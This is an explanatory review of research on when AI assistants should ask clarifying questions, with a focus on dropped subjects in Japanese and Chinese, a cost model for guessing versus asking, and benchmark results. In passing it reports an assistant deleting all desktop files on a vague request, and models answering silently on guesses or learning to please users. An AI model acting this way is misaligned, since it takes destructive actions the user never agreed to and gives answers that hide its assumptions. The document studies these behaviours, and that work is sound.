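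Saparina and Lapata didn't ask users whether they liked the format, and the answer probably depends on the device. Berant, Chen, Fisch and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* that a list of interpretations can be cumbersome on a small screen or in a voice conversation. Two drafts of a Japanese email are easy to compare on a laptop, but hearing both read aloud in a car would be tedious.

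The database requests and passages were also in English, and the context limited the possible readings. Context also limits the readings of some zero pronouns. If the chat has mentioned only the user and Ms Tanaka, two drafts will probably cover whoever the omitted pronoun refers to. But a list of drafts can't cover a recipient who could be anyone at the company.

### Leaving the gap open

An assistant doesn't always have to fill a gap, even when it translates into English. In *項の復元は必要か？* (2026), a paper on whether translators need to restore omitted arguments, Nozue and colleagues give the example of a committee that reviews a new plan. The next Japanese sentence leaves out the subject and says only "approved the plan after deliberation". A translator can write "it approved the plan" or use the passive, "the plan was approved", which doesn't specify who approved it.

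The researchers took passages from Japanese newspapers whose last sentence omitted something mentioned earlier. They asked GPT-4o who or what was missing, and collected 100 cases it got right and 100 it got wrong. The model then translated the passages. The researchers scored the translation of each final sentence on a seven-point scale for how well it conveyed the meaning, and counted a score of 5 or more as a success.

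GPT-4o succeeded in 94% of the cases where it had identified the missing argument and 98% of those where it hadn't. Five of the six failures in the first group came from problems unrelated to the omission, such as mistranslated names, so the difference doesn't mean that failing to identify the argument helps. Both failures in the second group happened because GPT-4o filled in the wrong person or thing.

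GPT-4o usually avoided that mistake by leaving the missing argument out of the English. It included the argument in 61% of the cases where it had identified it, but only 38% of those where it hadn't. Among the 93 successful translations that left the argument out, 26 used a noun or gerund and another 26 used the passive. In English, a writer can use a noun phrase such as "approval of the plan" without saying who approved it.

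GPT-4o also did better in translation than its answers to the direct question suggested. In ten translations from the group where it had failed to identify the argument, it still named a specific person or thing, and it named the right one in eight of them.

Open wording worked because readers could fill in what was left out. In a check of 80 of the translations that omitted the argument, a reader could identify it from context and common sense every time. A reader who sees only the final sentence may not be able to.

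### Why the Chinese scores are much lower

Nozue and colleagues' success rate above 90% doesn't necessarily contradict the results of Li and colleagues, whose models translated only 35% to 44% of Chinese zero pronouns correctly. Li and colleagues judged every zero pronoun separately, whereas Nozue and colleagues scored whole sentences, and a sentence could succeed without any pronoun in place of the gap.

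The material differed too. In the Japanese passages, the missing person or thing always appeared in one of the three preceding sentences. The Chinese texts included phone calls, which often never mentioned the missing person or thing at all. The languages may also matter, because Japanese particles and verbs of giving offer clues that Chinese lacks.

Genre alone cannot explain the gap. The models got 19% to 39% of zero pronouns right in Chinese newswire, the genre closest to the Japanese articles, compared with 37% to 45% in phone calls. The newswire sample had just 31 zero pronouns, so its scores are rough, but they are not evidence that news is easier.

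The studies also used different models, and neither scored its translations by the other's method, so their results don't show how much each difference matters. Both results can be true, since a model may translate a sentence well without a pronoun and still choose the wrong one when it includes one. When an assistant isn't sure who is meant, the Japanese study is a good reason to try a wording without a pronoun before guessing "he" or "she".

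### When the assistant has to name someone

Whether an open wording is good enough depends on what the text is for. Suppose a user's meeting notes include this line:

金曜までに資料を送ることになりました
*Kin'yō made ni shiryō o okuru koto ni narimashita*
"It was decided that Ø would send the materials by Friday."

In a summary, "The materials will go out by Friday" is accurate and sounds natural. In a to-do list, the same sentence is nearly useless, because nobody will know whose job it is. The assistant could put "owner not specified" next to the task, so the user sees what is missing without the assistant guessing who is responsible.

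An assistant that sends the email itself has even less room to leave the recipient unspecified, because rewording the message can't fill in the "To" field. If the address book has two people called Sato, choosing the first means guessing silently, even if the message names no one. In the document that sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". It advises assistants to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask when appropriate.

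Developers can also build a check into the tools. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) describes a lookup that returns a record's ID only if the user has supplied a matching street. It cites earlier work in which a different check stopped agents from acting on the wrong person or thing, although they completed fewer tasks.

An email lookup could return an address only when details the user has given, such as a surname and a department, match exactly one person. "Tell Sato in accounts" would meet this condition if only one Sato works there, but the original request would not, because *tsutaete* includes no details about the recipient.

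## Deciding when to ask, and wording the question

If the address book has two people called Sato, an assistant that has to send the absence message must ask which one the user means. Most decisions are less obvious because the assistant could act on a fairly good guess. It can decide by weighing the likely harm of a wrong guess against the inconvenience of a question.

### Guessing versus asking

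Let *p* be the probability that the assistant's best reading of a request is right, *L* the cost to the user if the assistant acts on a wrong reading, and *c* the cost of a question that settles the matter. A correct guess costs nothing, so guessing costs (1 − p)L on average. A question costs c every time, even when the guess would have been right. Asking is therefore better when

(1 − p)L > c

or, after rearranging, when

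p < 1 − c/L

Suppose the Osaka user's calendar shows that Ms Sato is organising tomorrow's meeting. The assistant's best reading is that the user will be absent and wants to tell her, and this has an 80% chance of being right (p = 0.8). Noticing and fixing a wrong draft counts as 1 unit of trouble, and answering a question counts as half that (c = 0.5). These numbers are illustrative.

If the assistant is only writing a draft, L is 1 and a silent guess has an expected loss of 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, less than that of a question. Stating the assumption lowers the expected loss further. A note such as "I took this to be your own absence" might reduce the loss from a mistake from 1 to 0.3, and reading it might add 0.05, for a total of 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.05 = 0.11.

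If the assistant sends the message at once, a mistake is much more serious because the user can't take the message back. With L = 20, the expected loss from guessing is 0.2 × 20 = 4, eight times the loss from asking, so the assistant should ask.

| | Draft (L = 1) | Sent at once (L = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Silent guess | 0.2 | 4 |
| Stated assumption | 0.11 | Too late to help |
| Clarifying question | 0.5 | 0.5 |

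For a draft, asking is better than guessing silently only if p, the probability that the guess is right, is below 0.5. For a message that goes out immediately, the threshold is 0.975, so the assistant should ask unless it is almost certain of its guess.

With these numbers, asking a question is never better than stating an assumption when the assistant is only drafting. Even if the assistant's reading were certain to be wrong, the loss would be only 0.35 with a note attached. Above about p = 0.93, guessing silently has the lowest expected loss, because the note is no longer worth the time it takes to read.

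Some email programs hold a message for a few seconds so that the sender can cancel it. An assistant could use that delay to tell the user what it assumed and let them stop the message. If the harm from a caught mistake is 0.3 and the harm from a missed one is 20, this would be better than asking only if users caught more than nine out of ten wrong messages. People who have just handed a job to an assistant are unlikely to watch it that closely.

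### Estimating the numbers

The rule depends on a good estimate of p, but Sijan and colleagues' Bangla test and Sasaki and Yamamoto's search test both suggest that models are often overconfident.

Overconfidence does little harm when the assistant is drafting a message. If it puts p at 0.99 when the true figure is 0.8, it will guess silently, with a loss of 0.2, when stating its assumption would have reduced the loss to 0.11. When it is sending the message, the same error raises the loss from 0.5 to 4. Developers should therefore not rely on the model's own confidence to determine whether it takes an action that the user can't undo. A fixed rule is safer, such as requiring the assistant to confirm any recipient the user hasn't named.

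A request with several readings doesn't always need a clarifying question. Often one reading is much likelier than the rest, and the assistant can usually go with it. For example, Zhang and Choi (2025) point out in *Clarify When Necessary* that "She's from Boston" rarely means Boston, Georgia. They tested GPT-3 on ambiguous questions with and without clarification. Clarification raised its score by 18 points when every meaning of a question counted equally, but by only 10 points when the meanings people most often had in mind counted for more, because the model had already guessed many of those. GPT-3 is obsolete, but common meanings should be easier to guess for any model.

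Zhang and Choi estimate the uncertainty by simulating several exchanges in which a user answers a clarifying question, then measuring how much the users' intentions vary. For the meeting request, if ten simulated users all meant their own absence, the assistant could skip asking who will be absent. If they named seven different recipients, it should ask who the recipient is. In four of six combinations of model and task, their method was better than the alternatives at identifying the cases that clarification would improve. But a model that always simulates the same user will be as overconfident as one that just reports its confidence, and Saparina and Lapata found that a small model kept choosing the same reading however often they asked.

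Asking is also pointless if the assistant can't use the answer. An assistant that can't write humble Japanese, for example, has little reason to ask whether the recipient is a client. Zhang and Choi gave models ambiguous English sentences and checked whether they preferred the French translation that the user intended. Each sentence had two possible translations, so a model would be right half the time without clarification. With clarification, GPT-3 was right 86% of the time, but the smaller of two LLaMA-2 models was right only 43% of the time. Zhang and Choi attribute the low score to that model's poor translation skills.

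How much trouble a question causes depends on the user's situation. Someone at a keyboard can answer in two seconds, while someone driving has to listen to the question first. If the assistant is working through a list of tasks overnight, the question may go unanswered until morning. With p = 0.8 and L = 20, guessing is better only when the trouble of asking exceeds 4. Even then, the assistant can leave the message as a draft instead of sending it on a guess, and get on with its other work.

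Developers who can't put a number on c can limit the number of questions instead. Zhang and Choi evaluate models this way, letting a model ask about a fixed percentage of requests and requiring it to choose the ones where clarification should help most. A developer could, for example, allow questions on 5% of requests and use them where (1 − p)L is largest. An email to an unnamed recipient would then take priority over a shopping list with a vague item.

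One question about several gaps can be worth asking even when no single gap justifies a question. Suppose a draft has two gaps, the assistant has a 70% chance of filling each one correctly, and a question is half as much trouble for the user as a wrong draft. Neither gap justifies a question by itself, because the chance of a wrong guess is 0.3, which is below 0.5. But if the two guesses are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51, so one question that settles both gaps is slightly better than guessing silently. Two separate questions would be worse than guessing, because together they are as much trouble as a wrong draft.

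### Guidance from OpenAI and Anthropic

The desktop clean-up example comes from the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version on 29 October 2026. It organises the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent.

Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the old one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. By his account, a model that gets an ambiguous question should cover all the possibilities if it can and seek clarification when it needs to. OpenAI warns against following instructions only literally, but also against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". Covering the possibilities works well for drafting a message but not for sending one, because two contradictory messages to Ms Sato would be worse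 than one wrong one.

The new version also has a subsection on context. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says it explains how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's understanding of what people intend. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should use what it knows about the user without overgeneralising from it or overriding details of the request, and should work it in silently or naturally where possible.

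Filling in missing details from context can conflict with stating assumptions. If the user sent the last six absence messages to Ms Sato, that is good evidence that she is the recipient this time. An assistant can put her name at the top of a draft without comment, because the user can see it there. If it sends the message without telling the user who it assumed the recipient was, it is making a silent guess, however much evidence it has.

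OpenAI's rules for agents, which act on the user's behalf, bear more directly on sending. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added two principles in September 2025. An agent should act only within a scope the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, and it should prefer reversible actions and disclose irreversible ones. In the decision rule, choosing a reversible action lowers L. It is doubtful whether *tsutaete* ("tell") counts as implicit agreement to send an email to someone the user hasn't named. Mowshowitz notes that the October 2026 version lets users override the principle on side effects. A user can therefore tell the assistant to send messages without checking, which is reasonable if they understand the risk.

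Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude’s Constitution*, in which Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) say they want Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to pay attention to unstated goals and standards. Because waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks that Claude carries out alone, they suggest that Claude look for ways to ask a question and keep working in the meantime. They also say that pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before a potentially destructive action. This advice is close to the decision rule but doesn't include numbers.

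Both companies give this advice for requests in general. The constitution doesn't specifically address dropped subjects or politeness levels. OpenAI's release note on the October update, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, covers context, memory and personalisation but doesn't mention language. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI did add a default on following relevant social norms. Choosing *itashimasu* for a manager is one such norm, but a model would have to infer that the default applies to it.

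### Is asking ruder in some cultures?

A developer might worry that Japanese or Korean users would find a clarifying question rude, or feel that a good assistant should have understood without asking. If they do, c would be higher for them, and the assistant should guess more often.

In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) tested the related claim that people in different cultures clarify misunderstandings in different ways. They recorded families and friends talking in 12 languages from five continents, including English, Russian, Mandarin (in Taiwan), Lao and Argentine Sign Language. In 48.5 hours of conversation, listeners signalled a problem with what someone had just said 2,053 times, or about once every 1.4 minutes. In every language, people rarely went five minutes without doing so.

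Three kinds of question made up 92% of these cases, and all 12 languages had them:

- **Open request:** "Huh?"
- **Request about one part:** "Who?"
- **Offer of an answer to confirm:** "She had a boy?"

People generally used the most specific question they could. They resorted to "Huh?" mainly when there was noise, when two people had talked at once or when they had been busy with something else. If "Huh?" didn't solve the problem, the next question was usually more specific.

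A specific question takes more work to ask but makes answering easier. Questions like "Huh?" averaged about four characters, but the other person typically had to repeat the whole remark. Offering a guess to confirm averaged 13 characters, and the reply could be just "yeah". Dingemanse and colleagues see asking the more specific question as a form of altruism, since saying "huh?" every time would be easiest for the confused listener. The question and answer together took about as long as the original remark. By that standard, clarifying a one-line request should take about one line, so an assistant that replies with four numbered questions is asking for too much.

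These findings are strong evidence against the idea that people in some cultures avoid asking for clarification. Mandarin speakers leave out subjects, which English speakers rarely do, yet both ask for clarification in much the same way. The sample did not include Japanese or Korean, but Dingemanse and colleagues cite separate research on how speakers of both languages word such questions, so they clearly ask them too.

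The study counted questions but did not measure how people felt about them, so it doesn't show that asking is equally polite everywhere. Friends and relatives can also say things to each other that a shop assistant can't say to a customer. Brown and Levinson argue that a question risks more offence when the listener has power over the speaker, as users do over their assistants. In a culture with a strong sense of rank, a question from an assistant might irritate people who would happily answer the same question from a sister.

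That possibility is a reason to word questions politely, but a weak reason to ask Japanese users less often. In the sending example, rudeness would have to make a question eight times as bad before guessing became the better choice. Sending a message to the wrong manager would be embarrassing in any culture, and probably more so in one where rank matters.

### Offering an answer to confirm

More direct evidence comes from a Japanese text-chat experiment that Komatani, Takeda and Nakano, in *Question Types for Knowledge Acquisition in LLM-based Dialogue Systems*, presented at SIGDIAL 2026, a conference on dialogue systems. A user mentioned one of 30 foods that the system treated as unknown, and the system then tried to find out which country the food came from. It did this in one of three ways. For *hákarl*, an Icelandic dish of fermented shark, they were:

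- **Explicit question:** "Is hakarl an Icelandic dish?"
- **Implicit question:** "Icelandic food is distinctive."
- **Wh-question:** "What country is hakarl from?"

The implicit version is grammatically a statement. It assumes Iceland, so the user has to object if that is wrong. Linguists use "wh-question" for questions with words such as "who", "what" or "where", even in languages where those words don't begin with "wh".

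The researchers recruited people online for 273 sessions, which produced 1,135 short conversations. The table shows how often a question led to a correct answer. A language model judged the answers, and a manual check of 100 judgments confirmed 96 of them.

| | Human users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit question | 94.8% | 99.2% |
| Implicit question | 93.5% | 99.9% |
| Wh-question | 82.0% | 94.2% |

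Some of the wh-questions failed because the user answered at the wrong level of detail. One user, asked which country *khao man gai* (chicken and rice) comes from, said it was popular in Southeast Asia. Similarly, if an assistant asks "Who should I tell?", the user might reply "the team", which isn't an address.

Users also rated how annoying each conversation was on a five-point scale. The type of question made little difference, and conversations with more questions were, if anything, rated slightly less annoying. Komatani and colleagues found explicit questions more annoying in an earlier study with scripted dialogue, but not in this one. They suggest that the effort of finding an answer may matter more, such as when a user has to look up where a dish comes from.

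These results fit the pattern in ordinary conversation, where people offer an answer for the other person to confirm when they can. But the system always offered the right country, so the experiment didn't test what happens when an assistant suggests the wrong person. Some users will type "yes" without reading carefully, which is dangerous when the suggestion is wrong. The participants also had no task of their own, so they may have been more patient than someone trying to cancel a meeting in a hurry. And users know who should get their message better than they know where a dish comes from, so an open question like "who?" may work better for the absence message than open questions did for food.

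Komatani and colleagues recommend an explicit question when the system needs a clear confirmation and a wh-question when it has no plausible answer to offer. They see implicit questions as a natural way to strengthen a guess. An assistant about to send an email should ask an explicit question, because a user who ignores an implicit one hasn't agreed to anything.

### A poor question and a good one in Japanese

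A clarifying question in a pro-drop language can have the same gaps as the request. This one is polite and grammatical:

欠席するとお伝えすればよろしいですか？
*Kesseki suru to otsutae sureba yoroshii desu ka?*
"Shall I tell [someone] that [someone] will be absent?"

The user will say *hai* ("yes"), which will give the assistant no new information. The Korean version, 불참한다고 전해 드릴까요? (*Bulchamhandago jeonhae deurilkkayo?*), has the same problem. A developer who reads the replies only in English translation might miss it, because a translator would probably add "them" and "you".

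A better question puts the likely reading into words:

ご自身が欠席されることを、主催者の佐藤さんにお伝えすればよろしいですか？
*Go-jishin ga kesseki sareru koto o, shusaisha no Satō-san ni otsutae sureba yoroshii desu ka?*
"Shall I tell Ms Sato, the organiser, that you yourself will be absent?"

If the user answers *hai* ("yes") here, that confirms both the absentee and the recipient. The word *go-jishin* ("yourself") sounds a little heavy, but it is needed because the respectful *kesseki sareru* ("be absent") rules out only the assistant as the absentee and could refer to the user's boss as well as the user. Adding "the organiser" shows which Sato the assistant means.

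The question becomes less useful if the answer is no. A user who replies いえ、田中さんです (*Ie, Tanaka-san desu*, "No, Ms Tanaka") may mean that Ms Tanaka is the one who will be absent or that she should get the message. Combining two guesses in one question is therefore best when both are likely to be right. If the absentee is fairly certain but the recipient could be anyone, the assistant can offer the first and ask about the second:

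ご自身が欠席されることを、どなたにお伝えしましょうか？
*Go-jishin ga kesseki sareru koto o, donata ni otsutae shimashō ka?*
"Whom shall I tell that you yourself will be absent?"

On a screen, the assistant can avoid the problem by showing the finished message above a send button, with separate labels for 宛先 ("to") and 欠席者 ("absent"). The user can approve it with one tap or correct the wrong label. A voice assistant has no labels to show, so if the first answer is no, it should ask about one person at a time.

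## What assistants do by default

In most published tests, models answer ambiguous or incomplete requests without asking for clarification, even though they may be able to write a good clarifying question. They ask more often when prompted to, but some then keep asking after the user has answered.

### Direct answers to ambiguous questions

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 English trivia questions, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has a different answer for each film version. The models date from 2023 to 2025 and include GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 and Qwen2.5. In one test they had to answer the questions, and in another they had to judge whether each question was ambiguous. These are the results for six of them, as percentages:

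| Model | Judged ambiguous questions ambiguous | Judged clear questions ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about them when given passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 51.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 30.4 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7 | 61.6 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 68.2 | 1.9 | 1.0 |

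Eight of the ten models recognised between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous questions, but none asked about more than 5% of them. Most asked about even fewer when the researchers supplied related Wikipedia passages. The passages made answers more accurate, but a passage about the 1982 film doesn't show that the user meant that film. A calendar entry could mislead an assistant in the same way, by naming a plausible recipient the user didn't have in mind.

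Su and Cardie describe the models as knowing that a question is ambiguous but not showing it. The second column of the table suggests that the models were worse at recognizing ambiguity than this implies. GPT-4o also judged 62% of the clear questions ambiguous, and Qwen2.5-14B hardly distinguished clear questions from ambiguous ones. Sasaki and Yamamoto found the same problem with Japanese questions. An assistant that acted on such judgments would ask for clarification far too often, so some reluctance to ask is sensible, but a rate of 0.5% is hard to defend.

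The smallest differences in the table mean little because GPT-5 Nano, which sorted the responses, labeled them inconsistently. It marked 99.5% of GPT-4.1's responses to ambiguous questions as answers, 0.3% as containing a question and none as refusals, yet only 91.7% as answers with neither a question nor a refusal.

The labels also don't separate silent guesses from hedging, because an answer that states its assumption still counts as a direct answer. Wen and colleagues distinguished the two in their tests of three research agents, one of which used GPT-5.4. Most of the incomplete questions were in English, and the agents had no instructions for handling them. All three agents most often answered without acknowledging the gap. When they did acknowledge it, they usually stated an assumption and went ahead without asking.

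Stating an assumption didn't improve the reports. For three of the four kinds of incomplete question, quality fell further when the agent stated an assumption than when it showed no sign of noticing the gap. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because agents notice the gaps that are hardest to fill, which seems likely. The main benefit of stating an assumption is that the user can correct it, but the test had no user.

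### Ambiguity in a model's internal states

A model might register an ambiguity internally without mentioning it. Kaide and Inoue (2026), in *LLMエージェントにおける指示曖昧性の内部表現解析*, looked for this in five small models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, released in 2025. They gave the models instructions for placing blocks in a virtual world. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict from a model's internal activations whether an instruction was clear, and compared the probe's predictions with what the model wrote.

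The paper is in Japanese and illustrates the problem with 緑のブロックを上に乗せて ("put the green block on top"), which doesn't specify what to put it on. But the test data seem to be in English. They come from IGLU 2022, a collection of building instructions, and the researchers detected reports of ambiguity by searching for English phrases such as "not specified". So the results don't show how models handle omissions in Japanese.

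The scores are macro F1, which weights clear and ambiguous instructions equally and is about 0.5 for random guessing. With no hint that an instruction might be ambiguous, Qwen3-14B's written output scored between 0.49 and 0.51, while the probe scored between 0.61 and 0.66. The researchers then told the model to write "AMBIGUOUS" if it couldn't carry out an unclear instruction. With this hint, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, the gap largely disappeared, with 0.624 for the output and 0.625 for the probe. The smaller Qwen3-4B still had a gap, scoring 0.51 for the output and 0.61 for the probe.

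The probe's advantage is weak evidence that the models contained relevant information missing from their written answers. The probe was trained on thousands of labelled instructions, whereas the models were given a few examples at most. Kaide and Inoue acknowledge that the probe may have relied on shortcuts. They also cite an earlier study in which BERT, a much older language model, scored 0.73 after training on this kind of task, so some of the clues may lie in the wording of the instructions.

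The hint also made Qwen3-14B worse at carrying out clear instructions. Without examples or step-by-step reasoning, the share it carried out correctly fell from 24% to 10%. With both, it fell only from 53% to 49%, so a developer who adds such a hint should probably include examples too.

### When models ask more than people

In another building game, models asked about some ambiguous phrases that people did not ask about. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) used 100 English conversations between an "architect", who could see the target structure, and a "builder", who had to build it. Annotators had found 16 phrases that could refer to more than one thing in the virtual world, such as "the red end" of a row with two red ends. The human builders asked about none of them. Given the same conversations, Llama 3.3 70B asked about five and a small version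 of DeepSeek-R1 asked about three.

People mostly asked questions about the task, such as which colour to use or which way a row should run. They also placed blocks and then typed "like this?", which the models never did. Models asked about colours and positions too, but less than people did, according to Madge and colleagues.

Sixteen phrases are too few to give a reliable rate, but the result is so unlike Su and Cardie's that it needs an explanation. The most obvious explanation is the prompt, which required the model to include a question if an instruction was potentially unclear and set a reply format with a field for one. Su and Cardie asked for an answer in their prompt. Kaide and Inoue's models had a similar building task but no such instruction in the condition without a hint, and their written output identified ambiguity no better than chance.

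The human builders also had good reason to guess. When an architect asked for a block on each side of "the previous one", the builder chose the wrong block, then fixed it after the architect pointed out the mistake. Under the decision rule in the previous section, a mistake that takes seconds to undo rarely justifies a question. The models had no reason to avoid questions, because the experiment didn't continue the conversation or measure whether a question helped.

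Madge and colleagues credit reasoning with making models ask more questions. Reasoning may contribute, but Llama 3.3, which asked the most questions overall, isn't a reasoning model like DeepSeek-R1. Llama 2 asked more after seeing an example of step-by-step reasoning, but the example included a clarifying question, so the model may just have copied it.

### Searching instead of asking

Tests of search agents cover newer models and a language other than English. For *When Search Agents Should Ask*, Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) wrote 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, that an agent can answer only by looking up several facts in turn. Each has one to three ambiguities or errors. One mentions an award-winning game by the studio Pathea, which has two such games. An agent that picks the wrong one will look up the wrong publisher next, and its later searches will still return plausible results.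 *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) describes the same danger in conversations, where an early assumption affects every later turn and may become apparent only in the final answer.

The agents could ask a simulated user, played by another model, who would supply the missing clue. With a neutral prompt that didn't mention ambiguity, this is how nine models from the first half of 2026 dealt with the same 146 ambiguous points (in percent):

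| Model | Asked | Guessed after up to three searches | Guessed after more searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.6 | 24.7 | 15.8 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 48.6 | 19.2 | 32.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 32.2 | 26.0 | 41.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.5 | 41.1 | 27.4 |
| MiMo-v2.5-Pro | 29.5 | 19.2 | 51.4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 28.1 | 41.1 | 30.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 25.4 | 52.1 | 22.6 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 23.3 | 34.9 | 41.8 |
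| Hunyuan 3.0 | 23.3 | 24.0 | 52.7 |

Every model except Gemini guessed more often than it asked. On average, agents that searched and then asked got past the ambiguous point 93% of the time, compared with 57% for those that guessed after a few searches and 52% for those that guessed after a longer search. A longer search can find more award-winning games, for example, but it can't show which one the user meant.

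This comparison makes asking look better than it would be with real users, because the simulated user always had the right clue and never lost patience. The questions that led to long searches may also have been harder. But ambiguity clearly caused many wrong answers. Gemini answered 41% of the ambiguous questions correctly, and 81% when the researchers removed the ambiguity.

Tao and colleagues also tested a prompt that told the agents to watch for ambiguity and ask when necessary. Across ten models, the average F1 score for detecting ambiguity rose from 45% to 65%, but the share of correct final answers rose only from 29% to 34%. With the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 asked nearly twice as many questions but got slightly fewer final answers right. After asking, an agent still has to use the reply properly and complete the remaining steps.

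More reasoning helped too. When Doubao worked at high instead of medium effort, the share of ambiguities it caught rose from 37% to 47%.

A model that rarely asks questions may still be good at asking them. Qwen3.6-Max asked only 0.07 questions per task with the neutral prompt, but when it did ask, it asked about the right thing 95% of the time.

### Asking again after the user has answered

*ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests what models do later in a conversation. Its 6,120 short synthetic dialogues begin with an ambiguous request and a clarifying question. The simulated user then gives a precise answer, refuses to give one, or says something vague, contradictory, false or off the subject. The assistant should get on with the task after a precise answer or a refusal, and should usually ask again in the other cases.

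These are some of the results, in percent. The first two columns show how often the model correctly chose between asking and answering, and the other two show how often it asked again when it should have answered:

| Model | Right choice, first turn | Right choice, second turn | Asked again after a precise answer | Asked again after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 77.7 | 72.1 | 30.8 | 59.3 |
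| o3 | 71.8 | 64.2 | 44.1 | 43.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4 | 72.4 | 51.3 | 85.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.1 | 74.8 | 63.2 | 64.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.1 | 77.1 | 29.6 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.4 | 57.9 | 3.4 | 27.1 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that models tend to answer too early, especially later in a conversation. This is true of Qwen2.5-7B, which answered 64% of the time after a user gave a vague reply. Gemini and Claude instead tended to keep asking questions when they should have answered. When users declined to clarify, typically with a reply like "Just make the plan for me. Anything is fine", Gemini usually asked another question.

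The decline over the conversation is also smaller than reported. Averaged over all ten models, the published scores fall from 77% on the first turn to 54% on the second and 49% on the third. But each model's second-turn score is almost exactly its first-turn score multiplied by its average in a separate table of second-turn choices. For Qwen2.5-7B, 0.874 × 0.579 = 0.506, and the published score is 50.6%. Luo and colleagues seem to have counted a second turn as correct only if the model also got the first one right. The second-turn choices alone were right 71% of the time, so the decline from the first turn to the second was about 6 points, not 23.

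The prompt may have led models to ask too often, since it required a question whenever essential information was missing. It also required each response to begin with either "The answer is" or "The clarifying question is", which discouraged models from stating an assumption and proceeding, often the best response to a user who refuses to choose.

Luo and colleagues reduced both kinds of error with a system that records which details the user has supplied and predicts the user's type. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's second-turn score from 58% to 88% but lowered its score after precise answers from 97% to 85%. The system chose among the same six user types that the researchers had used to write the dialogues, so it may do worse with real people.

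### How rewards affect asking

Training may explain part of the tendency to guess. Developers train assistants partly on preference data, which records which of two responses people or models judged better. If the judges see only one exchange, a clarifying question is at a disadvantage. Suppose they compare a finished absence message with the question "Who will be absent?" Most will probably assume that the user will be absent, so they will prefer the message to a question that delays it. A model trained on their choices learns to write the message without asking.

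Scoring for a single correct answer has a similar effect. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 on average, while a clarifying question scores 0. Asking can score higher only if the scoring includes the answer the assistant gives after the user replies.

Su and Cardie blame rewards of this kind for the lack of questions, but they didn't train a model to test the idea. Kaide and Inoue similarly suggest that models may carry out unclear instructions because they have learned to please users. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, tested the reverse by rewarding a model for asking. They removed important details from exam-style questions in English and kept a list of what was missing. A second model played the user and revealed a detail only when asked. It also judged the responses, which earned these rewards:

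| What the model did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answered before the last turn | −2 |
| Asked about none of the missing details | −0.8 |
| Asked about some of them | 0.8 |
| Asked about all of them | 1 |
| Gave a correct answer on the last turn | 1 |
| Gave a wrong answer on the last turn | −1 |
| Was still asking on the last turn | −2 |

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, in this way. On AskBench, their test of incomplete questions, its accuracy rose from 33% to 62%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 57% and GPT-4.1 at 50%. It obtained all the missing details before answering in 68% of cases, up from 21%. The original model reached 49% accuracy when prompted to ask questions as an expert would, so a developer who can't retrain a model can get a good part of the benefit from a prompt.

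Some of the gain came from better answers rather than better questions, because accuracy on complete medical questions also rose after training, from 65% to 94%. The maths results better isolate the effect of asking questions, since accuracy barely changed on complete problems, from 76% to 78%, but rose from 42% to 73% on incomplete ones.

The trained model also asked too many questions. On a separate set of tasks, it asked for clarification on 94% of the vague ones, up from 65%, but it started without asking on only 63% of the clear ones, down from 100%. The published percentages for clear tasks are all multiples of one-eighth, so there may have been as few as eight of these tasks, and the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

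The rewards made some drop predictable. Every question in the training data had something wrong with it, and answering before the last turn always lost the model 2 points, so it could not learn that some requests can be answered without asking a question first. Zhao and colleagues say developers can adjust this bias to suit the cost of an interaction. An obvious way would be to add complete requests to the training data and reward immediate answers to them. Saparina and Lapata did something similar when they rewarded their model for giving a single answer to a clear request.

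The experiment shows that rewards can make a model ask more questions. It doesn't prove that preference data made existing assistants ask so few, since prompts that require an answer could also explain much of the behaviour in these tests.

### Newer models and other languages

The newest models in these studies, such as GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, date from the first half of 2026. Nobody seems to have published comparable results for the models people use in December 2026. The search agents asked far more often than the older models in Su and Cardie's test, but this doesn't show that newer models ask more in general. Ambiguity is easier to notice when a search returns two award-winning games than when a model sees only a trivia question.

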